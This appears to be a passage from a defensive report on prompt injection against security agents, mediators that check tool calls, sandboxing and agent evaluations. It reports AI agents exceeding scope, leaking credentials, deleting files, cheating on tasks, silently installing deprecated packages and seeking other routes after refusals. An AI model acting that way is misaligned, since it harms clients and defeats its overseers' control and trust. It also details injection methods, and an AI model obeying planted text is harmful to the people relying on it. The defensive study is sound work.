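The weakness lies in how the model handles the combined text in step 2. The orchestrator can label some text as the user's and some as a tool's, but the model receives those labels as more tokens. It relates tokens through attention, softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices computed from the tokens and d is the size of the vectors being compared. Nothing in this formula marks a token as trusted. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions inside tool results, but the model may still follow them.

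### *Hacking the AI Hackers*

In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested CAI, a framework whose agents scan systems and exploit flaws. They set up a hostile web server, asked CAI to assess it, and tried 14 variants of planted text ten times each. Before they added new defences, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average.

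In one run, the agent checked the server's headers, found nothing odd and fetched the page. It mistook the planted text for evidence of a flaw and prepared a command that would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. The researchers intercepted the command. In another run, the agent sent its environment variables, settings that often include API keys, to the server.

CAI already labelled server replies as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that the model treated the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy, but the label may have had no effect.

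They then added four layers of defence:

- CAI runs its commands inside a container, which limits the damage a bad command can do.
- A filter searches web replies for signs of injection before the model reads them.
- Another filter stops the agent from saving certain kinds of suspicious script.
- Further checks, some of them by a model, cover what enters and leaves the agent.

With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. That result is much weaker evidence than the 91.4% success rate. The filters look for phrases and command patterns from the tested attacks, and the researchers used the same 14 variants before and after. A reworded attack might get through. The lead author works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and Rynning had reported the original flaw, so nobody independent designed the attacks or judged the defence. The company had little reason to exaggerate how easily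 a server could hijack its own product, but the 91.4% applies only to attacks the researchers had developed to work.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning do not name the model that ran the agent, so readers cannot tell from their result how much a newer model would help. They call their defences fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways to bypass them.

### Using injection against intruders

Heckel's 2024 Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, used the same weakness against attacking agents. Heckel put text in a decoy server's banner, the line that identifies the server's software. An attacking agent reads the banner when it scans the network with Nmap. Heckel tested agents based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Large 2, with three trials for each combination of model and text.

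Appeals to stop because the attack was wrong worked in only one of nine trials, whereas a planted command worked in all nine. Heckel then warned the agents that scan results might contain an injection. With the warning, GPT-4o ignored the command in every trial, but the other two models still followed it in every trial. A subtler version still worked on GPT-4o every time, leading it to download a file disguised as an attack tool. Three trials per model are very few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three times in about one case in twenty.

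Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a fuller system called Mantis. It runs decoys beside the real services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Mantis sends its planted text only after someone exploits a decoy, and formats it so human readers don't see it. Agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress, and text that appeared to help their attack worked better than an explicit order to stop.

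Mantis can lead the agent into an endless fake file system, which wastes the attacker's time and model fees. In the tests, no agent tried to leave. Mantis can also lead the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three open-source agents, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a success only if the agent failed to break in and Mantis achieved its aim, and they report that Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time. They chose three target machines rated "very easy" as the hardest case for Mantis, because an agent that quickly finds a real flaw may never reach the decoy.

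Both methods can harm authorised testers. Mantis treats exploiting a decoy as proof of bad intent, but testers are hired to exploit flaws. A tester's agent could waste the client's budget in the fake file system, or give the defender control of a machine that holds other clients' data. Heckel's banner is even less selective because it reaches everyone who scans the server. A tester should ask before the work starts whether the client's network contains such decoys.

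Taking over an intruder's machine may also be illegal, and the machine may belong to another victim. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems and add that a careful attacker can isolate the agent's machine, which would make a counterattack much less useful.

Defensive injection should also become less effective as models get better at resisting injection in general. Heckel predicted this for simple defensive injections. Intruders can use resistant models too, so success against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 is weak evidence of how well these defences work now.

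### Poisoned tool descriptions

To plant text in a tool's results, an attacker has to control something the agent examines, such as a server or a file. A tool's supplier can reach the model earlier, through the tool's description, which orchestrators commonly load before work begins. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) explain in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* that a poisoned description can therefore redirect an agent even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, the description of a free hash-lookup tool could lead an agent to misuse a trusted disassembler.

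Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested attacks on every part of a tool that the model handles:

| Part of the tool | Example of an attack |
|---|---|
| Name | The name closely resembles that of a trusted tool |
| Description | It contains an unrelated instruction, or praise that makes the model prefer the tool |
| Arguments | The tool requests information it does not need |
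| Result | It impersonates the user, or gives a false error with a harmful "fix" |

The benchmark has 2,000 attack instances of 12 types and uses 405 tools. The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. Among the models Zhang and colleagues tested, those better at using tools were also more vulnerable, because the attacks only work if the model follows instructions and writes valid tool calls. This pattern may not hold for newer models trained to resist injection.

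Tool descriptions are easier to check than tool results because they seldom change. A person can review a description once, and the orchestrator can refuse to load the tool if the description later changes. Song and colleagues automate the review by having a model summarise the tool's code and compare the summary with the description. For instance, the description of a hash-lookup tool might contain an instruction to copy files elsewhere, which nothing in the tool's code would match.

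Song and colleagues' method correctly classified 93.8% of 503 tools as poisoned or not. Labeling every tool poisoned would have been 75% accurate, because 377 of them were. The comparison with PromptArmor is more informative, since that detector reads only a tool's description and missed 61% of the poisoned tools. Song and colleagues' method also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide, and it relies on the code itself being harmless.

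### Private data in tool arguments

An injection can change what a tool call contains without changing which tool the agent chooses. After several phases of a test, an agent may know the client's internal host names and passwords, which it needs for the work. An injection could get the agent to include them in a query to an outside lookup service, a disclosure the client has not agreed to.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, measured this kind of disclosure with invented customer data. They asked five models to prepare a product offer for a customer whose age, gender, income and occupation were provided. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed, with varying force, that the offer required these details. The privacy instructions ranged from none to an explicit ban that took precedence over any such memo.

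The models put at least one protected value into the tool's arguments in 60 of 120 sessions, with rates from 20.8% to 75.0% depending on the model. They did so in 20 of the 30 sessions whose prompt contained no privacy rule and in 40 of the 90 whose prompt contained one. Under the strictest rule, the three Claude models disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions and the two DeepSeek models in none of 12. The lowest overall rate, 5 of 24 sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5, is misleadingly low because the scoring program could read that model's arguments in only 14 sessions.

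The researchers recorded these proposed calls without sending anything. The visible replies were not a reliable sign of disclosure. The DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions, and a search of their replies found no mention of making an exception to a rule. A reviewer therefore has to see the calls' arguments, which many chat applications hide.

### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
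|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Nothing in any single case; it lowers the average success rate | An unfamiliar or repeated attack may work |
| Filtering text | The filter removes the patterns it recognises | Reworded attacks pass, and the filter may block harmless text |
| Separating reading from acting | Raw hostile text does not reach the part that makes or approves calls | False facts can still cross the boundary |
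| Limiting data flow | Code blocks every flow the rules forbid, whatever the model decides | The rules may be wrong, or the model may reach a false conclusion |

Developers train models on simulated attacks, and the results depend on how good those attacks are. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A low success rate can therefore mean only that the attackers were weak.

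Filters can make an agent much less useful. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 629 indirect attacks against agents doing simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without a defence, the most effective style of attack succeeded 45.1% of the time. A detection model cut this to 3.6%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 85% to 40%. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted, cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% and task completion without an attack to 62.5%. Encoding can also hide an instruction or leaked data from a filter that looks only for readable text.

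AgentVisor, Ying and colleagues' own system, separates reading from acting. One model does the work, and another checks each call before it runs. The checking model sees the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a brief record of earlier calls, but never the raw pages or files. It checks three things:

- The tool suits the agent's role.
- The call serves the user's request.
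- Details such as an email's recipient match that request.

If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and the number of completed tasks fell by an average of 1.45%. However, the orchestrator runs the revised call without checking it again, and Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, not ones that a program had optimised. The second check would also be weak in a penetration test, because an instruction such as "find and exploit flaws in this server" could justify almost any command.

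A stricter design gives no tools to the model that reads hostile material. That model may return only values in fixed fields, such as a port number or one of five file types, and a different model decides what to do with them. A planted sentence cannot pass through a field that accepts only numbers, though the number may be false. However, the second model does not receive unusual details that have no field.

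Data-flow limits use code to label each value with its source and permitted recipients, and the labels follow the value through the run. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to block indirect injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Dong and colleagues propose a similar check on every argument, based on its source, purpose and destination. The mediator, ordinary code that decides whether each proposed call runs, can enforce such rules.

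Rules about untrusted data need care in security work because almost everything a tester's agent does depends on what the target sent. A ban on using any untrusted value would stop the agent from examining a port it had just found. A developer could let the agent use port numbers and in-scope addresses from a server's reply but not pass free text from the reply to a shell. Even perfect rules of this kind would not prevent text in a malware sample from misleading the agent into reporting that the sample is harmless.

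### Injection rates in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include measured injection rates. The table uses VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and for the coding tests of Opus 4.8, and figures for the general tests from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It also uses figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The general tests come from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models.

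| Model and month | Setting | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

| Model and month | Test | Attempts | Reported success |
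|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI, indirect | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, August | OpenAI, indirect | Rate per attempt | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | OpenAI, indirect | Rate per attempt | 2.94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better against direct injection, where GPT-Red's attacks succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%.

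Only the two Gray Swan rows for Claude allow a fairly direct comparison between models. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than Opus 4.6, but this could be because the attacker was stronger rather than because the model is weaker. Developers also change their tests, as Anthropic did when it added a new injection benchmark for Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. In late 2025, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rates were lower, probably because scenarios range from easy to attack to nearly impossible. The single-attempt rate is therefore not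 enough to estimate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5, improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. This rate is the share of individual attacks that worked. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.

Security agents are likely to face repeated attempts. A hostile server can put different text on each of its pages, and a malware author can try many versions on a public model before releasing one that works. These published tests mostly cover ordinary coding, browsing and office work, so an agent told to run exploits may be easier to mislead. If 2% of injections succeeded, a team analysing 1,000 samples that contain them would have about 20 hijacked runs. The analysis machine should therefore hold no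 client credentials and have no route to the internal network.

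## Checking every call outside the model

Hostile text can lead a model to propose a harmful call, but the call has no effect until the orchestrator runs it. The mediator checks the call just before it runs.

### Why a prompt cannot enforce scope

Suppose an agent's prompt contains the rule "test only shop.example". The rule makes calls to other hosts less likely, but no code checks each call against it. If the model writes a call to another host, the orchestrator runs it.

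Noumi and colleagues state the alternative formally. Let D be the authorised scope and a be a proposed call. The mediator computes

g(a) = 1 if the target of a is in D, and 0 otherwise

and runs the call only if g(a) = 1. The probability that an out-of-scope call runs is then zero, even if an attacker fully controls the model, because the model can only propose calls. With a prompt alone, the probability is at least as high as the attacker's chance of getting the model to propose such a call. Operating systems have long controlled programs in this way, with a component called a reference monitor.

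The guarantee holds only if the code identifies the target correctly, every call passes through the check, and the agent cannot change the list of permitted targets. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, adds that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. A mediator can fail too, but a person can examine and test a short program and a list of hosts far more thoroughly than a model's behaviour.

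Noumi and colleagues give three reasons why a rule in a prompt fails. The model's choices vary from run to run, the rule can drop out of a long context, and injected text can override it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found similar failures among 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 38 reports, lost one from the context window in 28, and followed an attacker's instruction in 21. People post such reports when something goes wrong, so the counts do not measure how often these failures happen. But the cases of lost instructions show that better obedience would not be enough, because a model cannot follow a rule that is no longer in its input.

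### What better models change

Choosing a different model can greatly reduce the number of bad proposals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without added safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

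The 0.09% may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks optimised against the model in use would probably do better.

Agents also exceed their scope without prompt injection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its cyber safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned attack actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. A newer model is therefore not always safer, and even a low measured rate cannot guarantee that the next call will stay within scope.

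A well-behaved model is still worth paying for, because it also avoids harmful actions that the rules allow.

### Why a valid argument can still be hostile

An orchestrator usually checks that a call names a real tool and that its arguments fit the schema. Ananto and colleagues describe an attack that passes both checks. The attacker writes a complete tool call in the orchestrator's format and asks the model to repeat it, and the orchestrator runs the repeated text as a call. Nothing in the call shows that the attacker chose the tool and arguments. The researchers reproduced the attack in six orchestration frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

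Database programmers solved a similar problem with parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

A tool should therefore check its own arguments as if a stranger had sent them, and many tools don't.

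### How ToFu turns a description into a test

Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, so it misses a tool that opens a forbidden file and returns normally. ToFu, a system Ananto and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a tool's description to determine what the tool should not do.

Suppose a tool has a text argument called `path`, described as a file within the workspace. ToFu tests it as follows:

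1. A model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a library of 74. Here it picks one for paths that leave a permitted folder, and specifies that the tool must reject them.
2. The model adapts stored test inputs to the tool's schema.
3. A fuzzer varies these inputs for 60 seconds, keeping every call valid.
4. If the tool is written in Python, tracing code records each file it opens. Ordinary code works out the file's real location and reports a violation if it lies outside the workspace.

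The model takes no part in the final verdict. ToFu cannot trace JavaScript tools in this way, so it mostly checks whether they accepted a forbidden input without an error.

ToFu first reported 508 possible bugs, and manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect the 343 faulty tools mentioned earlier (10% of 3,405) and 118 servers (43% of 273).

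| Type of bug | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns input unescaped, so a browser might run it as code |
| Path traversal | 64 | Opens files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Lets input forge or corrupt log entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Sends requests to addresses the caller should not reach |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sends out data it should keep |
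| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of the input as a system command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to delete a working file |

About two-thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, whose harm depends on what later displays or processes the text. The 43% is therefore not the share of servers an attacker could take over.

Another reason the share of affected tools is uncertain is that many of the 3,405 tools never ran properly. One full run of ToFu executed only about 1,500. If all 343 affected tools came from a group of that size, the share among tested tools would be closer to 23%.

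The servers are not a random sample either. Ananto and colleagues started from a public catalogue and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. They then dropped servers that failed to install, or that needed a login or an outside service to complete any call. The results may not apply to commercial servers or to wrappers around security scanners.

A tool meant to run code can run harmful code without violating its description, so ToFu does not count that as a bug. ToFu also misses flaws that leave no trace while the tool runs, such as some faulty access settings. A developer who finds no bugs with ToFu still has to decide whether the agent should have the tool.

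### Abandoned tool servers

Publishers can fix a bug only if someone still maintains the code. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, November 2026) describes research by Glow Labs, a team at the security firm Glow. When one developer asked for a GitHub server, the agent chose an archived one from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains.

Glow Labs examined recorded sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such an outdated server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the name from the model's training data. The team looked only at these sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest outdated servers.

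The researchers found four serious flaws in the archived servers. The worst, in a server that controls a browser, lets a prompt injection start any program on the machine. The developer has approved web browsing, so the orchestrator lets the call through. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and will not fix it. The outdated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, though one user or automated build can account for many of them.

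Telling the agent to check a package before installing it is not enough. In one session, the agent read a notice that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. A person should approve each server in advance and pin its version, and the agent should not have permission to install others.

### Building a mediator

The mediator needs a policy that someone writes before the run, based on the owner's written authorisation. The policy for a test of an online shop might look like this:

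```json
{
  "hosts": ["shop.example"],
  "addresses": ["203.0.113.20"],
  "rules": [
    { "method": "GET", "path": "/api/catalogue/*" },
    { "method": "GET", "path": "/go/*" },
    { "method": "DELETE", "path": "/api/products/*", "approval": true }
  ],
  "requests_per_minute": 60,
  "spending_cap_pence": 0
}
```

For each web request the agent proposes, the mediator takes these steps:

1. It writes the proposed call to a log, so that refused calls leave a trace too.
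2. It extracts the host name and compares the whole name with the list. A looser test for addresses that contain `shop.example` would also accept `shop.example.other.test`.
3. It looks up the numerical address behind the name, checks that against the policy and connects to that same address. Without this step, whoever controls the domain name could point it at a machine inside the tester's own network, or change it between the check and the connection.
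4. It looks for a rule that allows this method on this path and refuses the call if there is none. The method alone is not enough, because some sites change data in response to GET.
5. If the rule requires approval and nobody has approved this exact call, the mediator stores the call and stops.
6. It counts the request against the rate limit and reserves the most money the call could cost. If it waited until afterwards to record the cost, two calls running in parallel could spend the same money.
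7. It sends the request with automatic redirects turned off. If the reply points to another address, the mediator treats that as a new call and starts again from the first step.
8. It logs the outcome and returns the reply to the model.

The mediator has to send the request itself or carry all of the tool's traffic. Otherwise, a flawed tool can connect elsewhere after the mediator has approved its call. Ananto and colleagues found a WordPress tool server that fetched any address the caller supplied, including one on the machine running the server.

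Tools other than web clients need their own checks. For example, Noumi and colleagues' mediator rejects arguments that contain a second target. A scanner may have an option that reads more targets from a file, and checking only the main target would miss them.

Payments need a narrower permission than a total budget. *Trident* (2026) presents a monitor that takes the recipient's account from a trusted vendor record and allows one payment to it. A successful payment uses up the permission, so injected text cannot trigger a second one. If a call matches no rule but is allowed by a general policy above the task's rules, *Trident* asks the user. It does not ask the model that wrote the rules to add another, because the agent's requests could then shape the policy.

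*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant pattern for defending agents. It reports that CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks where each value came from, solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. An agent can therefore remain useful under strict rules, at least for the office-style tasks in that benchmark.

### Three calls through the mediator

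The agent first proposes `GET https://shop.example/api/catalogue/search?q=lamp`. The host is on the list and resolves to 203.0.113.20. The first rule allows the method and path, and the agent has made only 11 requests in the past minute. The mediator sends the request, logs status 200 and returns the results.

Next, the agent proposes `GET https://shop.example/go/spring-sale`. This request also passes, but the shop replies with a redirect to `https://partner.example.net/sale`. An ordinary web library would follow the redirect automatically and send traffic to a company that has not authorised it. The mediator instead repeats its checks on the new address, finds that the host is not on the list and returns `Redirect to partner.example.net refused: outside the authorised scope. No request sent to that host.` The agent can still report that the redirect exists.

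The third proposal is `DELETE https://shop.example/api/products/P-118`. It passes the host, address and rule checks, but the matching rule requires approval. The mediator sends nothing and shows the tester the product's name, whether a backup exists and what the call would remove. If the tester approves, the mediator repeats its checks, because the host's address may have changed during the wait, and then sends the request once. The approval covers only P-118, so if the agent changes the number to P-119, it has to wait for a new decision.

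### Isolation, credentials and outgoing traffic

An agent with a shell can bypass a mediator that checks only its other tools. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a limit on file tools did not apply to the shell. When the orchestrator blocked its reading tool from opening a file, for example, an agent could still print the file with `cat`. Blocking commands by name doesn't solve this, because a script can delete a file without using a blocked command. The operating system and the network therefore have to enforce limits on everything the shell starts.

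Isolation means running the agent's tools in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files needed for the job. A virtual machine is better for malware because a container shares the host's kernel. During the ToFu tests, four tool servers disturbed the test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path outside its notes folder, a third closed terminal sessions it did not own, and the fourth started processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues ran the fuzzers in a sandbox with read-only system files to contain such damage.

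A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted project files they had permission to write and leaked credentials available inside the sandbox. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as a build that needs files from outside. Some orchestrators then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A security team can reduce that work by preparing one machine image for each kind of job and removing the option to run commands outside the sandbox.

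A firewall outside the sandbox should allow traffic only to the mediator. A script then cannot connect to any other host, even if nobody noticed the address in the script. Domain-name lookups need the same limit, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names a program looks up. These limits matter even when no attacker has tampered with the agent. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents powered by the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online in a UK safety evaluation.

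Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the rights its task requires. The agent that reads the shop's catalogue should use an account that cannot delete products, and the deletion test should use a separate account that expires when the test ends. An account limited in this way would have prevented the agent at Replit from wiping the live data.

David C recommends a stricter rule of thumb, which came from a discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, the model's rights should drop to that person's. Someone who sends a suspicious file has no right to the client's passwords, so the agent that reads the file shouldn't have access to them either. A tester's agent sometimes needs a login, and using a test account limits the damage.

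The log and the policy belong outside the sandbox too. A local Git history is a poor safety record because the agent can delete it. Someone should also watch the log for refused calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and repeated failures can give early warning.

### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

Many orchestrators ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

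Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers might take more care with real work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which supports its automatic alternative, a model that reviews each action. That model blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but it let the other 11% through, so it cannot replace fixed rules on scope.

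Clear descriptions do not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action saw each one described in plain language, yet they approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40%).

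Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about (67%). They saw fewer requests overall, so fewer interruptions alone did not make people stricter. Many of the excessive actions seemed helpful, and nobody risked real money or data.

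In security work, the mediator should refuse out-of-scope calls without asking the user, who usually has no authority over someone else's system. It can let reversible actions run and ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. Users may also pay more attention to a plan than to single commands. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual approval requests, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

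Making an agent's changes reversible can replace many approval requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. In 112 routine tasks, the file system required fewer user decisions than the ordinary setup and matched its 99% success rate. A file system cannot take back a request already sent to another company's server or a password the agent has already read.

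Approval requests from the mediator should describe the action's effect. In 31 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, users had approved or been shown requests that gave them too little information. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action and asking for extra confirmation if not.

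### What the permitted scope still allows

An agent can do harm without breaking any of the mediator's rules. If it may edit products, it can set every price to zero. If it may post reviews on the shop's site, it can publish a client's password there, and the firewall will let the post through because the host is permitted.

Trusted sources can also give the mediator wrong data. In *Trident*'s design, a payment goes to the account in the vendor record, so if someone had altered that record, the payment would go to the wrong account. *Agenra* describes the same weakness, in which a compromised directory supplies a wrong address and the monitor still follows its rule correctly.

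After a refusal, the agent may just look for another permitted route. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The policy therefore has to cover every route to the effect the owner wants to prevent, such as deleting a product.

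Checks on values can catch some of this harm. *ConfGuard*, which protects agents that plan machine maintenance, tests whether a proposed value is physically consistent with a model of the equipment. The shop's mediator could similarly refuse any price change over 20%, though it would still accept a wrong price within that limit. The mediator also cannot verify the agent's final report, because an agent can obey every rule and still report a flaw that does not exist.

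## What these agents achieve and how to check their findings

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Evaluators can see whether a model has reached its goal in a simulation, but a tester on a client's network often has only the agent's report and must work out which of its claims are true.

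### The UK institute's test

The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one contained no weak path for models to find. The models started on a Kali Linux machine with no company login and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

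*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of successful runs and the median times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Progress has been quick. In April, the first model to complete a smaller, weakly defended AISI network, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

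Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the conditions, several of which favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
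- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The test therefore shows what an attacker might do with such a model if its safeguards were missing or failed. It does not show what the public version's safeguards would allow, or whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion during a typical 15-hour run. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

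Real networks could be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Most companies use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, and many have old, forgotten systems that would give an attacker more ways in. A better orchestrator, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the models' results.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% on this network, and are weak evidence about performance on other networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' security abilities, reports a separate test on challenges using real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the most difficult group, "Elite".

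### Ten professionals on a university network

A year earlier, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared agents with ten paid professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). They built ARTEMIS, an agent system in which a supervising model starts sub-agents and a triage step checks findings before submission. The comparison covered up to ten hours of work, and the score rewarded findings that were severe or technically difficult.

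| Participant | Rank among 15 | Findings submitted | Share valid | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | $18 |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted two and the cheaper version five, even though both had the triage step. Each version submitted only 11 findings, so these results give only a rough estimate of its accuracy. The better version had nine valid findings out of 11, which is consistent with a true rate of valid findings anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

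In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. But the $18 version ranked seventh, and the version that ranked second cost about as much as the professional. The agents' costs don't include the researcher who watched them throughout or the university employee who monitored the network.

The agents and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight professionals found a serious flaw that required working through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page.

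In the study, Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, but ARTEMIS carried it out with the same underlying models. One product's refusal is therefore weak evidence that nobody can use its model for an attack. The study cannot show whether an intruder would have escaped notice, because the university's staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may find more flaws and make fewer false claims.

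### Anthropic's report of an intrusion campaign

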